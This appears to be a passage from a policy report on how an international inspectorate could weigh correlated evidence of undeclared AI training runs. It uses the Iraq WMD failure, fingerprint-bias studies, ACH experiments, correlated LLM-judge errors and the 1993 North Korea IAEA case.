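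Indicators can also share a cause outside the site. If a government starts to subsidise data centres, then new loads, new cooling plants and badly documented chip imports may all appear in the same year.

### One assumption behind several judgements

Three of the five indicators depend on the inspectorate's list of lawful sites and chip owners. The load and the building count as unexplained, and the chips as unmatched, only because they are missing from the list. If the list is out of date, all three indicators may be false alarms.

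Suppose there is a 20% chance that the list is poor. With a poor list, the probabilities of the three signs in an innocent state are 0.6, 0.65 and 0.6. With a good one they are 0.1, 0.15 and 0.1. The averages are 0.2, 0.25 and 0.2, exactly the figures the inspectorate used. Multiplying the averages gives a probability of 0.01 that all three signs appear without a run. The correct figure is

0.2 x (0.6 x 0.65 x 0.6) + 0.8 x (0.1 x 0.15 x 0.1) = 0.048,

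nearly five times as high. Every individual number was right, and the result was still badly wrong.

### Deception

A rival state that wants to provoke an inspection could coach a witness and forge shipping records to match her story. Her testimony and the records would then agree because the same people had prepared both.

A state that wants to hide a run can also suppress several signs together. In the earlier calculation, finding none of the five signs multiplied the odds of a run by about 0.04 and lowered the 2% prior to less than 0.1%. Suppose instead that 30% of states carrying out a secret run would try seriously to conceal it, and that doing so would remove all five signs 80% of the time. The probability of seeing nothing, given a run, is then at least 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Finding nothing therefore can't multiply the odds by less than 0.24, however many such signs are missing, and the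 probability of a run stays at about 0.5% or above.

### Looking harder at a suspect

Selective scrutiny creates a related error. Once analysts suspect a site, they buy more images of it, ask more questions about its owners and read more of its paperwork. Some of what they find will look odd, as it would at almost any site examined as closely.

Suppose analysts make 20 separate checks. Each has a 30% chance of turning up something odd if the site hosted an undeclared run, and a 10% chance if it did not. They find three oddities and write them up, each with a ratio of 3, for a product of 27. But 17 checks found nothing, and each of those has a ratio of 0.7 / 0.9. The total is

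27 x (0.7 / 0.9)^17 = about 0.38.

The full set of results is evidence against an undeclared training run. Even a site with no such run would show three or more oddities in 20 checks about a third of the time.

The inspectorate can guard against this by recording every check it makes, including those that find nothing unusual. It can also examine in the same detail a few similar buildings that nobody suspects. If those buildings have as many odd features as the suspicious one, the features are weak evidence of undeclared training.

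### How American agencies misjudged Iraq in 2002

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies jointly judged, with high confidence, that Iraq had biological and chemical weapons. Most also had moderate confidence that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no biological stockpiles, no substantial chemical stockpiles and no attempt to rebuild the nuclear programme after 1991.

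The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) called US intelligence agencies "dead wrong" in almost all of their judgements about Iraq's weapons. The Commission interviewed hundreds of people and drew on the Butler review of 2004, the British inquiry into the same failure. The report's *Case Study* chapter on Iraq shows how a few errors supported many conclusions.

The biological judgement depended mainly on an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile plants. That service passed his accounts to the US Defense Department's human intelligence service, which distributed almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The October estimate cited multiple sources for the mobile plants, but the three besides Curveball had supplied only one report each.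 One of the three later retracted his story. The Defense Department had issued a notice in May 2002 that another was a fabricator, but it never withdrew his report, and analysts were using the report again by July.

Each part of the system left the checking to another. The Defense Department's service saw its job as passing on reports and thought analysts should decide whether Curveball was credible. The analysts could judge whether his account was technically plausible, but they had no access to him. A senior CIA official heard from the foreign service that Curveball might be a fabricator, but at first he didn't think it mattered much because he assumed the agencies had other sources.

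Some of the apparent confirmation was weak evidence. CIA analysts pointed out that buildings were where Curveball had said they were. A colleague who doubted him replied that this showed only that he had been there, and that he could have learned some of the rest from published material. Satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the mobile plants used, but analysts discounted this, speculating that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to deceive them.

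After the invasion, troops found two trailers. Curveball said that parts he saw in photographs resembled those in the mobile plants he had described, so he was helping to confirm his own story. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that the trailers were almost certainly built to make hydrogen. Travel records later showed that Curveball had been outside Iraq at the time of a fatal accident he claimed to have witnessed. The CIA and the Defense Department withdrew his reports in 2004.

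The CIA suspected that Curveball, an Iraqi informant, had lied to obtain permanent asylum. An AI inspectorate would face the same risk if it adopted Scher's proposal to offer asylum to whistleblowers. The offer could bring forward honest witnesses, but it would also give people the same reason to invent a secret training run, even if they had never met.

The nuclear judgement depended on aluminium tubes. In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of them, made of a high-strength alloy. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely for artillery rockets. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

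The CIA was reassured that the US Army's specialists in conventional weapons also considered the tubes a poor choice for rockets. But the group's two main analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's existing rocket, so their agreement added almost no evidence. In September 2002 the CIA also turned down an officer's suggestion to obtain the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, on the grounds that it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges.

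Iraq said the tubes were for rockets. CIA analysts called this a cover story and counted it as a sign of concealment. But Iraq would probably have said the same whether it was true or false, so the statement should have had a likelihood ratio close to 1. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee was more careful. It agreed that Iraq could use the tubes in centrifuges after some modification, but noted that no definitive intelligence connected them to a nuclear programme.

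Other evidence for a nuclear programme was also weak. Three reports from a foreign intelligence service described a deal to buy uranium from Niger, and all three were based on forged documents. The Department of Energy, which was right about the tubes, relied partly on these reports when it agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its programme.

For chemical weapons, the agencies built one inference on another. Satellite images showed a type of tanker truck that Iraq had used to move chemical weapons in the 1980s. Analysts inferred that the trucks were moving such weapons again. They inferred from the amount of traffic that the weapons had already reached the army's supply system, then that Iraq had added to its stock within the past year, and finally that it had restarted production. If each step had an 80% chance of being right given that the one before was right, the whole chain would have only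 a 41% chance of being right. The steps also looked like four separate findings, although all depended on what the trucks were carrying.

The errors then spread from biological to chemical weapons. A CIA analyst told the Commission that much of the confidence about chemical weapons was "built on" confidence about biological weapons. Some chemical weapons specialists had doubts about the size of the stockpile, but Curveball's reports persuaded them that Iraq was hiding things. One fabricator therefore strengthened two judgements that readers of the estimate would have taken as separate.

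The Commission found that repeated reports in the president's daily briefings gave an impression of growing confirmation, even when they came from the same source. The Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, notes that the October estimate contained more serious dissents than any other declassified estimate. But the public version mentioned only that some "specialists" disagreed about the tubes.

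Political pressure could have been another common cause, because agreement between agencies is less informative if the White House pushes them all towards the same answer. The Commission found no evidence that pressure had changed the assessments, but in a commentary, the Carnegie Endowment (2005) considered the question unresolved. Either way, the documented errors in handling sources are serious enough to explain much of the failure.

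### Tracing evidence to its origin

An AI inspectorate could have found several of these links by asking where each piece of information began. A procedure for doing so might have five steps:

1. For each item, analysts record the person, sensor or document that first produced the information, as well as the organisation that delivered it. A government may refuse to name its source. In that case, two governments could let one trusted official compare the names and report only whether they match.
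2. They obtain the original wherever possible. An Italian journalist gave the Niger documents to the US embassy in Rome in October 2002, but the CIA's weapons analysts did not obtain copies until months later. When the IAEA received them, it immediately recognised them as forgeries. One gave a date as a Wednesday that was in fact a Friday.
3. They write down exactly what each piece of supporting evidence confirms, which may be as little as the location of a building.
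4. They group items with the same origin and give each group one ratio. If a second government has questioned the witness separately or checked her documents, the group's ratio can rise, but only by as much as the new work justifies.
5. They keep a list of every conclusion that uses each origin. If a source turns out to be unreliable, they can then correct all of them. In 2005 the American agencies still had no electronic system for tracking which finished assessments had used which sources.

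Analysts should then recalculate the probability, leaving out one group of indicators at a time. If the case for inspection fails without one of the groups, officials need to know that before they act on it.

### Recalculating the invented case

The inspectorate applies this procedure to its own file. It asks the government that supplied the trade records how it knew that the unmatched shipments contained AI chips. The customs entries list only computer equipment. An official had marked the shipments as AI chips after speaking to the engineer who later approached the inspectorate.

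If she is lying or mistaken, the boxes may have held ordinary computers, and there may be no gap in the chip records. The trade records and her report are therefore right or wrong together. The probability of seeing both is 0.25 if there was a run and 0.05 if there was not, the same as for her report alone. The joint ratio is therefore 5, instead of the 12.5 we would get by multiplying the separate ratios (2.5 x 5).

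A utility reported the electricity load and a satellite company the cooling equipment, but one lawful site could explain both. The inspectorate keeps the ratio of 3 for the load. Given the load, it puts the probability of heavy cooling at 0.8 if there was a run and 0.6 if there was not. The cooling therefore multiplies the ratio by only 0.8 / 0.6, or 1.33, which makes the joint ratio 4 instead of 9.

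| Group | Indicators | Shared explanation if there was no run | Ratio if independent | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Surprisingly strong model | Better algorithms, distillation or a published starting point | 4 | 4 |
| Site | Electricity load, cooling equipment | A lawful data centre, cryptocurrency mine or factory | 9 | 4 |
| Engineer | Insider's report, gap in chip records | She is lying or mistaken | 12.5 | 5 |

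The product falls from 450 to 4 x 4 x 5 = 80. The posterior odds are 80/49, or about 1.6, and the probability falls from 90% to about 62%. The inspectorate still has the same evidence, and its assessment of each indicator taken alone is unchanged.

Removing the engineer's group lowers the probability of a run to 25%, and removing either of the other two lowers it to 29%. A run is therefore more likely than not only when all three groups are included.

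### A ceiling on what similar signs can add

The corrected ratio of 4 for the site depends on a judgement about how often cooling accompanies a large load. The inspectorate can also calculate an upper limit without this judgement.

Let *e* be the probability that a state with no undeclared run has some lawful activity that could explain a whole set of signs. Let *q* be the probability that this activity, if it exists, would produce all of them. In a state with no run, the probability of seeing all the signs is then at least *e* x *q*, because this one activity alone produces them that often. If there was a run, the probability of seeing them all cannot be more than 1. The joint likelihood ratio therefore cannot exceed

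1 / (*e* x *q*).

Suppose there is a 5% chance that an innocent state has a lawful data centre of this size that nobody has catalogued, and an 80% chance that such a data centre would produce all the signs. The likelihood ratio is at most 1 / (0.05 x 0.8) = 25. With a prior of 2%, the posterior odds are at most 25/49, a probability of about 34%.

An inspectorate that ignored this limit could count backup generators, a substation, a new fibre-optic cable and five other features as eight signs with a ratio of 3 each, multiply them to get 6,561, and wrongly conclude that the posterior was above 99%. But a lawful data centre also has generators, a substation and a cable. As long as *q* stays at 0.8, the posterior cannot rise above 34%, however many such signs the inspectorate adds.

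The limit is also generous, because it assumes every undeclared run would produce all the signs. If only half would, the joint ratio could be at most 12.5 and the posterior at most about 20%.

The ceiling depends heavily on how common the lawful explanation is:

| Chance of a lawful explanation (*e*) | Highest possible ratio, with *q* = 0.8 | Highest possible posterior, from a 2% prior |
|---|---|---|
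| 1% | 125 | 72% |
| 5% | 25 | 34% |
| 20% | 6.25 | 11% |

The inspectorate can raise the limit by testing the lawful explanation. If it checks planning records, asks cloud companies about their sites and still finds no operator, *e* might fall from 5% to 1%, which would strengthen the case more than another photograph of the cooling towers. It can also look for a sign that a lawful data centre would not produce. For example, independent witness testimony with a likelihood ratio of 5 would raise the limit for all the evidence from 25 to 125, and the highest possible posterior from 34% to 72%.

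The formula also works for planted evidence, where *e* is the probability that a rival state has tried to frame the suspect and *q* is the probability that such an attempt would produce everything in the file.

### Treating independent signs as dependent

An inspectorate that has studied Iraq might overcorrect. If it treated all five indicators as versions of one suspicion and kept only the highest ratio, 5, it would put the probability of a run at 9% and might drop a case that deserved attention.

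American agencies had underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before the Gulf War of 1991. In November 1990 they thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated programme. They also estimated that Iraq might have produced up to 1,000 litres of biological agents, when it had produced more than 30,000. These were mainly failures to find evidence, but they show the danger of underestimating a hidden programme. They also made analysts in 2002 determined not to be fooled again.

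An analyst should merge two signs only if they can name a specific event that would produce both without a violation, and give its probability. Signs are not dependent just because they point to the same conclusion or were collected by the same team. Since one event can produce both signs, Koopmanschap and Barten recommend using independent detection methods. If two methods each find half of all hidden sites and fail for unrelated reasons, together they find 75%.

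In the invented case, the strong model and the suspicious site could have a common lawful cause. The laboratory might have used the building for thousands of small, permitted experiments that led to a better algorithm. Suppose this has a probability of 1% in an innocent state and would produce both the model and the site's two signs half the time. It would add 0.005 to the probability of seeing them without a run, which was 0.15 x 0.2 x 0.6 = 0.018, and the posterior would fall from 62% to about 56%. If the inspectorate instead merged the two groups and gave them a single ratio of 4, the posterior would fall to 29%. A weak link between two signs justifies a small correction, and in this case treating the link as a complete overlap would be a larger mistake than ignoring it.

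## Guarding against analyst bias

Every number in the inspectorate's calculation comes from someone's judgement, even after it has grouped the signs that fail together. Cooley and Moran write in *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards* that the IAEA must base its decisions on facts interpreted without preference or bias. An AI inspectorate cannot fully meet that standard, because nobody can look up the probability that an innocent state would produce a surprisingly strong model. But it can control what analysts know when they estimate such probabilities, and check their estimates afterwards.

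### Where judgement enters

Analysts choose which hypotheses to consider, including lawful explanations such as distillation. They also choose the two probabilities behind each likelihood ratio and decide what evidence to collect next.

Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes, can affect all of these choices. An analyst convinced that the 12-megawatt site hosted a training run might order more photographs of its cooling equipment instead of searching planning records for a lawful operator.

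Anchoring is the tendency to keep an estimate too close to the first number one hears. The inspectorate's first calculation gave 90%. An official who remembers that figure may feel that the corrected 62% is too low, even though the reasons for 90% no longer hold.

Knowing what colleagues have concluded can lead analysts to count evidence twice. Suppose the forensics team hears that an insider has reported a secret run, finds the model more suspicious, and raises its ratio from 4 to 8. The insider's report is already counted through its own ratio of 5. The product of the ratios rises from 80 to 160 and the posterior from 62% to 77%, though nobody has learned anything new about the model.

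### Fingerprint examiners who reversed their own decisions

After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the case to an innocent man, and several other examiners confirmed the match. *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) used this famous mistake to test five examiners with an average of 17 years' experience.

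The examiners had agreed months earlier to be tested at an unannounced time. A colleague gave each of them a pair of prints that the examiner had judged to be a match in a real criminal case in 2000, but said it was the pair that the FBI had wrongly matched. The examiners were told to ignore the background and look only at the prints.

Only one examiner found a match again. Three said the prints definitely did not match, and one said there was too little information to decide. Two other experts, who knew nothing about the study or the story, had confirmed that all five pairs matched.

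The study tested only five examiners and had no control group that looked at their old cases again without the misleading story. Some might have changed their minds anyway, since examiners sometimes reach different conclusions when they see the same prints twice (Kassin, Dror and Kukucka, 2013). But even if that happened one time in five, the probability of at least four of the five changing their decisions by chance would be less than 1%. The study is therefore good evidence that context can change an expert's decision, but weaker evidence of how often this happens in normal work, because the story almost gave away the answer.

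In earlier experiments by the same group, emotional context affected students' judgements only when the prints were ambiguous. Most of an AI inspectorate's evidence is ambiguous, so its analysts may be at least as vulnerable. *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a chapter based on a meta-analysis, finds no compelling evidence that confirmation bias affects intelligence analysis differently from other kinds of analysis.

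### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have mainly relied on structured techniques to reduce bias. After the September 2001 attacks and the failure over Iraq's weapons, a US law of 2004 made such techniques compulsory. One of the best known is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed for American intelligence analysts. It has eight steps:

1. Analysts list all the possible hypotheses, of which only one can be true.
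2. They list the relevant evidence, including their assumptions and any expected signs that are missing.
3. They draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. In each cell they mark whether the evidence is consistent with the hypothesis, inconsistent with it or irrelevant, with a double mark for especially strong evidence.
4. They delete evidence that does not help to distinguish between the hypotheses, and consider whether to add or combine hypotheses.
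5. They add up the inconsistent marks in each column. The hypothesis with the fewest is tentatively the most likely.
6. They check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical pieces of evidence were wrong or had another meaning.
7. They report how likely each hypothesis is and why they rejected the alternatives.
8. They list future observations that would strengthen or weaken the conclusion.

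The fifth step is the weakest, because it leaves out all the evidence in favour of a hypothesis. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example with five pieces of evidence. One hypothesis fits four of them very well and conflicts strongly with the fifth. Its rival is almost unrelated to the first four and conflicts mildly with the fifth. ACH ranks the rival higher because it conflicts less with the evidence.

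ACH also doesn't account for prior probability. In the invented case, an analyst might mark all five signs as inconsistent with an innocent state and consistent with an undeclared run. The undeclared run would then rank first, with no inconsistent marks to the innocent explanation's five, whether one state in ten cheats or one in a million. Analysts also score each row separately, so a power load and a cooling plant that share one lawful cause count as two marks against innocence.

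### Testing ACH on intelligence analysts

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, randomly divided 50 British intelligence analysts into two equal groups. One group was trained in ACH for half a day and had to use it, while the other could work however it chose.

The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew that the tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. They also knew which of 12 features, such as speaking a certain language, the man had, and how common each feature was in each tribe. By Bayes' rule, his most likely tribe was the one with 30% of the population, with a probability of 46%.

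| | ACH group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 12% | 52% |
| Identified all the relevant evidence | 92% | 68% |
| Considered how well each feature distinguished the tribes | 80% | 32% |
| Checked whether changed assumptions would alter the conclusion | 60% | 4% |

ACH made analysts more thorough but hardly more accurate. Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time. Only five of the 25 analysts in the ACH group followed the rule to count only inconsistent evidence, so the experiment tested ACH as trained analysts use it, which may differ from ACH as Heuer designed it. With so few people, the result is compatible with any effect from lowering the success rate by about 24 percentage points to raising it by 29.

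A defender of ACH could object that the task was too simple. Dhami and colleagues reply that a technique that fails on a simple problem is unlikely to succeed on a messy one. This reply is only partly convincing. The instructions named all four tribes, so the experiment could not test whether ACH helps analysts think of hypotheses they haven't been given, which may be its most useful function.

Mandel and colleagues analysed the probabilities that the same 50 analysts gave, and found the group without ACH slightly more accurate. Both papers report the same experiment, so they count as one test. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) reports that Martha Whitesmith, in separate research, found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which evidence arrives. The most favourable result comes from a 2008 experiment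 with 24 people, in which ACH reduced confirmation bias only among those with no analytic experience.

An inspectorate could reasonably keep the table as a checklist, since it seems to make people look at all the evidence. The inspectorate should replace the table's marks with likelihood ratios and start from a prior probability.

### Blind analysis in sequence

A more direct remedy is to withhold distracting information until analysts have committed to a number. Deciding what counts as distracting is difficult. An analyst needs any information that changes either of the two probabilities behind a likelihood ratio. Information that only makes a run more or less likely can be withheld, because it belongs elsewhere in the calculation.

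The forensics team should know about the laboratory's published work on efficient algorithms, because that work affects how easily the laboratory could have built the model lawfully. The team does not need to know that an insider has come forward. An analyst who judges the cooling equipment should know about the 12-megawatt load, because those two signs are dependent.

One case manager, who doesn't estimate any ratios, can see the whole file and release it in stages. Each analyst writes down both probabilities and the reasons for them. The manager then reveals more of the file. The analyst may revise the estimate but must leave the original on record and explain the change. If the only explanation is that a colleague has found something suspicious, the manager uses the original estimate.

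Dror and colleagues show why blind analysis might help, but they did not test it. The two outside experts who saw the prints without the story judged all five correctly, which is encouraging, but the study did not randomly assign experts to the two conditions. Blind analysis also becomes difficult once news of an allegation spreads. If the engineer has spoken to a newspaper, the inspectorate may have to find analysts who haven't read the article.

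### Numerical probabilities and scored forecasts

Asking analysts for numerical probabilities can expose errors that verbal estimates would hide. In an earlier experiment that Mandel and colleagues describe, students separately estimated the probability of terrorism by al-Qaeda and by everyone else. Their two answers added up to 2.4 times the probability that students gave for terrorism as a whole. The 50 British analysts made the same kind of mistake. An inspectorate that asks separately about each of the five routes to an undeclared run could likewise get answers that add up to far more than anyone's estimate for a run by any route. It can detect this if the answers are numbers, but not if analysts simply call each route "possible".

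Numerical forecasts can also be scored once the answer is known. A common measure is the Brier score,

(*p* - *o*)^2,

where *p* is the probability that the analyst gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

Confirmed undeclared runs would be too rare to test analysts' accuracy. But each investigation raises smaller questions that have answers within weeks, such as whether a reseller can produce at least 6,000 of the missing chips, or whether planning records name an operator for the site. If an analyst estimates these probabilities in advance, the results over a few years would show whether events the analyst considers 80% likely happen about 80% of the time.

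The inspectorate could correct for habitual bias in an analyst's probability estimates. Mandel and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident, and moving the probabilities closer to 0% or 100% removed much of the bias. A correction learned from questions about planning records might not suit a question about a secret training run, so the inspectorate should apply it cautiously.

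### Averaging separate estimates

In the tribe experiment, statistical methods helped far more than ACH. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged them across analysts, which cut the mean error by 61%. But every analyst had the same accurate information, so the errors came from how they reasoned. Analysts in a real case might all rely on one false report, and averaging would not remove that error.

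The benefit depends on how far the analysts' errors are related. Suppose *n* analysts estimate the same quantity. Their errors all have variance *s*^2 (the average squared error, if they are right on average), and each pair of errors has correlation *r*, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the analysts' average is

*s*^2 x (1 + (*n* - 1) x *r*) / *n*.

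The average of *m* unrelated estimates would have variance *s*^2 / *m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of analysts:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* - 1) x *r*).

Five analysts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as 5/3, or about 1.7, independent analysts. If the correlation is *r*, this effective number approaches 1/*r* as more analysts are added but never exceeds it.

| Analysts | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 |
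|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| No limit | No limit | 5 | 2 |

Averaging the estimates of two analysts whose errors are unrelated gives a slightly more accurate result than averaging those of a hundred analysts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. An inspectorate should therefore spend its money on a second team with different training, methods and sources before it enlarges the first. The teams should not talk to each other until both have recorded their estimates, because discussion makes their errors more correlated. If all the analysts learned from a manual that makes them too suspicious, their average estimate of the likelihood of undeclared training will still be too high.

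The inspectorate should not multiply the analysts' ratios, just as it should not count a report again for each channel it arrives through. If five analysts each give the strong model a ratio of 4, the inspectorate should use 4.

### AI systems as analysts

AI systems can read thousands of customs entries quickly, and asking another system for a second opinion takes little effort. The inspectorate can also easily keep them blind, because it decides which documents each one receives. It may therefore be tempted to ask a dozen systems and trust the majority.

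*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even if different companies had built them. The 60% is a rate of agreement, so it cannot be used as *r* in the formula.

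Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, later measured *r* by asking nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related, taking the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.2 independent judges. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9% of those unanimous answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation. Kohli estimates that human panels would count as 4.0 to 5.8, but the comparison is rough because it draws answers from a pool instead of following individual people.

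Three other studies used the same formula or a similar measure. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models choose the better of two answers. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used language tasks like Kohli's, and *SynthAVE* (2026) checked labels for online shopping.

| Study | AI judges | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models | 2.2 |
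| *SynthAVE* | 21 configurations | 2.6 |
| Li and colleagues | 32 models | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models, each with two prompts | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 1.4 |

The last row matters most to an inspectorate that wants the best systems. Its three models come from different companies and were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56.

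A panel with a low effective number can still be more accurate than any of its members, as the one in *SynthAVE* was. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. Mixing strong and weak models can reduce the overlap. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the effective number doubled from 1.9 to 3.8 and the majority vote's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three models in the table's last row still did better on their own, at 93.3%.

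All of these tasks had answers that researchers could check, and none resembled judging a secret training run. An inspectorate would have to measure *r* on its own practice cases with known answers before giving any weight to agreement between AI systems. It would also have to consider who built the systems, since the developers may be companies whose training runs it is supposed to check.

### The forensics team in the invented case

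The inspectorate gives the strong model to its forensics team before anyone on the team has heard of the insider. The team sees the model, its test scores and the laboratory's publications, but no information about the building or the chips.

Three analysts work separately. Each puts the probability of such a model at 0.6 if there was an undeclared run. If there was no run, they put it at 0.3, 0.15 and 0.075, which gives likelihood ratios of 2, 4 and 8. Because ratios multiply, the case manager takes their geometric mean, the cube root of 2 x 4 x 8, which is 4. The three trained together, so their errors may be correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, they count as 1.5 independent analysts. The manager therefore also records the posterior at each end of the range of ratios, 45% with a ratio of 2 and 77% with a ratio of 8.

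The manager then tells them about the engineer's report for the first time. One analyst wants to raise the team's ratio to 8. The manager asks what in the report makes it less likely that a lawful laboratory could have built this model. The analyst can't name anything, so the ratio stays at 4. If the engineer had said that the laboratory started from a particular published model, the team would have had a good reason to run the independence test and revise its estimate.

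The people who interview the engineer have not seen the satellite images, so they can't lead her towards the 12-megawatt site. The inspectorate also asks three AI systems to suggest lawful explanations that its analysts have missed. All three add that an undeclared run seems likely. The manager leaves the posterior at 62%, because the systems have read the same file as the analysts and their agreement is not a further indicator.

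## Deciding whether the case is strong enough for an inspection

A 62% probability that a state has broken an agreement is far too low for an inspectorate to declare a violation, but it may be high enough to request an inspection. A finding of violation can lead to sanctions and is hard to take back if it is mistaken. An inspection gathers more evidence, which can clear the state or incriminate it. Similarly, a doctor needs a much lower probability of cancer to order a scan than to operate.

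### The threshold rule

Let *p* be the posterior probability of an undeclared run. Let *B* be the benefit of inspecting a state that carried one out, and *C* the cost of inspecting a state that did not, both compared with staying away. On average, a visit is better than staying away if

*p* x *B* > (1 - *p*) x *C*,

which is the same as

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

The benefit includes catching a forbidden model before the state builds on it, and deterring other states. The cost includes the inspectors' time, idle chips, trade secrets that inspectors might see, and the resentment of a wrongly suspected government. Some of these costs can be estimated in dollars. At $2 per chip-hour, stopping 10,000 chips for three days costs about $1.4 million. The benefit of stopping a dangerous model is harder to value in dollars, but the rule uses only the ratio of *B* to *C*.

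The probability in the invented case is 90% if the five signs are independent, 62% after correcting for shared sources and causes, and at most 34% if there is a 5% chance that a single lawful activity exists that could explain all five.

| Benefit of inspecting a violator | Threshold | At 90% | At 62% | At 34% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three times *C* | 25% | Inspect | Inspect | Inspect |
| Equal to *C* | 50% | Inspect | Inspect | Do not inspect |
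| A third of *C* | 75% | Inspect | Do not inspect | Do not inspect |

The same formula shows why a finding of violation requires a higher probability than an inspection does. If a wrong finding did 19 times as much harm as a correct one did good, the threshold would be 95%, and even the uncorrected estimate of 90% would be too low.

The parties should agree on the ratio of *B* to *C* before any case arises. Otherwise, officials who already know that the figure in the file is 62% can choose whichever ratio gives the answer they want. In the US-Chinese agreement imagined in War on the Rocks, the two governments would similarly decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it.

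### What a visit could still find

The rule so far assumes that inspectors who visit a violator will find proof. If they would find it only with probability *f*, the expected benefit falls from *B* to *f* x *B*, and the threshold rises to

*C* / (*f* x *B* + *C*).

In the invented case, inspectors may go to the wrong place. Given the unexplained electricity load, the inspectorate's network gave an 89% chance that a run took place at a hidden site. Suppose this site is the 12-megawatt building, and that inspectors who arrived within a week would find proof there 60% of the time. Then *f* is 0.89 × 0.6, or about 53%. If they arrived three months later, after the operator had wiped the logs and moved the chips, they might find proof only 20% of the time, which would lower *f* to about 18%.

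| Benefit of inspecting a violator | Threshold if proof is certain | Within a week | After three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three times *C* | 25% | 38% | 65% |
| Equal to *C* | 50% | 65% | 85% |
| A third of *C* | 75% | 85% | 94% |

At 62%, a prompt visit is worthwhile only if the benefit is well above the cost, and a late visit isn't worthwhile in any row. These thresholds are still too favourable to inspection, because they leave out the harm done by visiting a guilty state and finding nothing. Other governments might take that result as proof of innocence, though finding nothing on a late visit should lower the probability of guilt only from 62% to 57%.

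### The refused request in North Korea

In 1992 and 1993 the IAEA had to decide how hard to press North Korea, which it suspected of hiding nuclear material. North Korea had declared in May 1992 that it had separated a small quantity of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and Hans Blix, the agency's director general, compared the two to gloves that did not match. The IAEA (1993) told the UN Security Council that its analyses pointed to several operations and some undeclared plutonium, but could not show whether the amount was grams or kilograms.

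American satellite pictures then suggested where the missing waste might be. They showed that a building that appeared to have one storey also had a lower floor, hidden by landscaping. Elsewhere, workers had covered an apparent waste store with earth, removed the road and planted trees. 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023) identifies the two as Building 500 and the Old Waste Site.

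The IAEA first tried to get access informally. In September 1992 North Korea let IAEA officials briefly visit Building 500, where they saw only the upper floor, and another suspected site, which they cleared. From late November the IAEA asked to return and take samples under an earlier invitation from the government. It thought North Korea would accept this more easily than a special inspection, which the IAEA had never requested at an undeclared site. After ten weeks without success, it formally requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993. In the request, it named both sites, asked for records of past operations and waste, and listed the inconsistencies.

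North Korea refused. It said the sites were military and objected that the IAEA had used information from a third party, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The agency answered that it could not ignore the pictures because its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration. It also offered to discuss how to protect military secrets. In March, North Korea announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April, the Board of Governors found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council.

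The Board based this finding on the denial of access, which left the IAEA unable to verify the declaration. It did not have to prove that North Korea had diverted plutonium. An AI agreement could likewise make refusing access a violation in itself, as Baker and colleagues suggest. Otherwise a state could block an inspection and then cite the lack of proof in its defense.

A refusal also supports the original suspicion, but less than it may seem to, because an innocent government might refuse to protect military secrets in the building. If 70% of guilty states and 35% of innocent ones would refuse, the likelihood ratio is 2, and a refusal raises the probability of guilt in the invented case from 62% to 77%.

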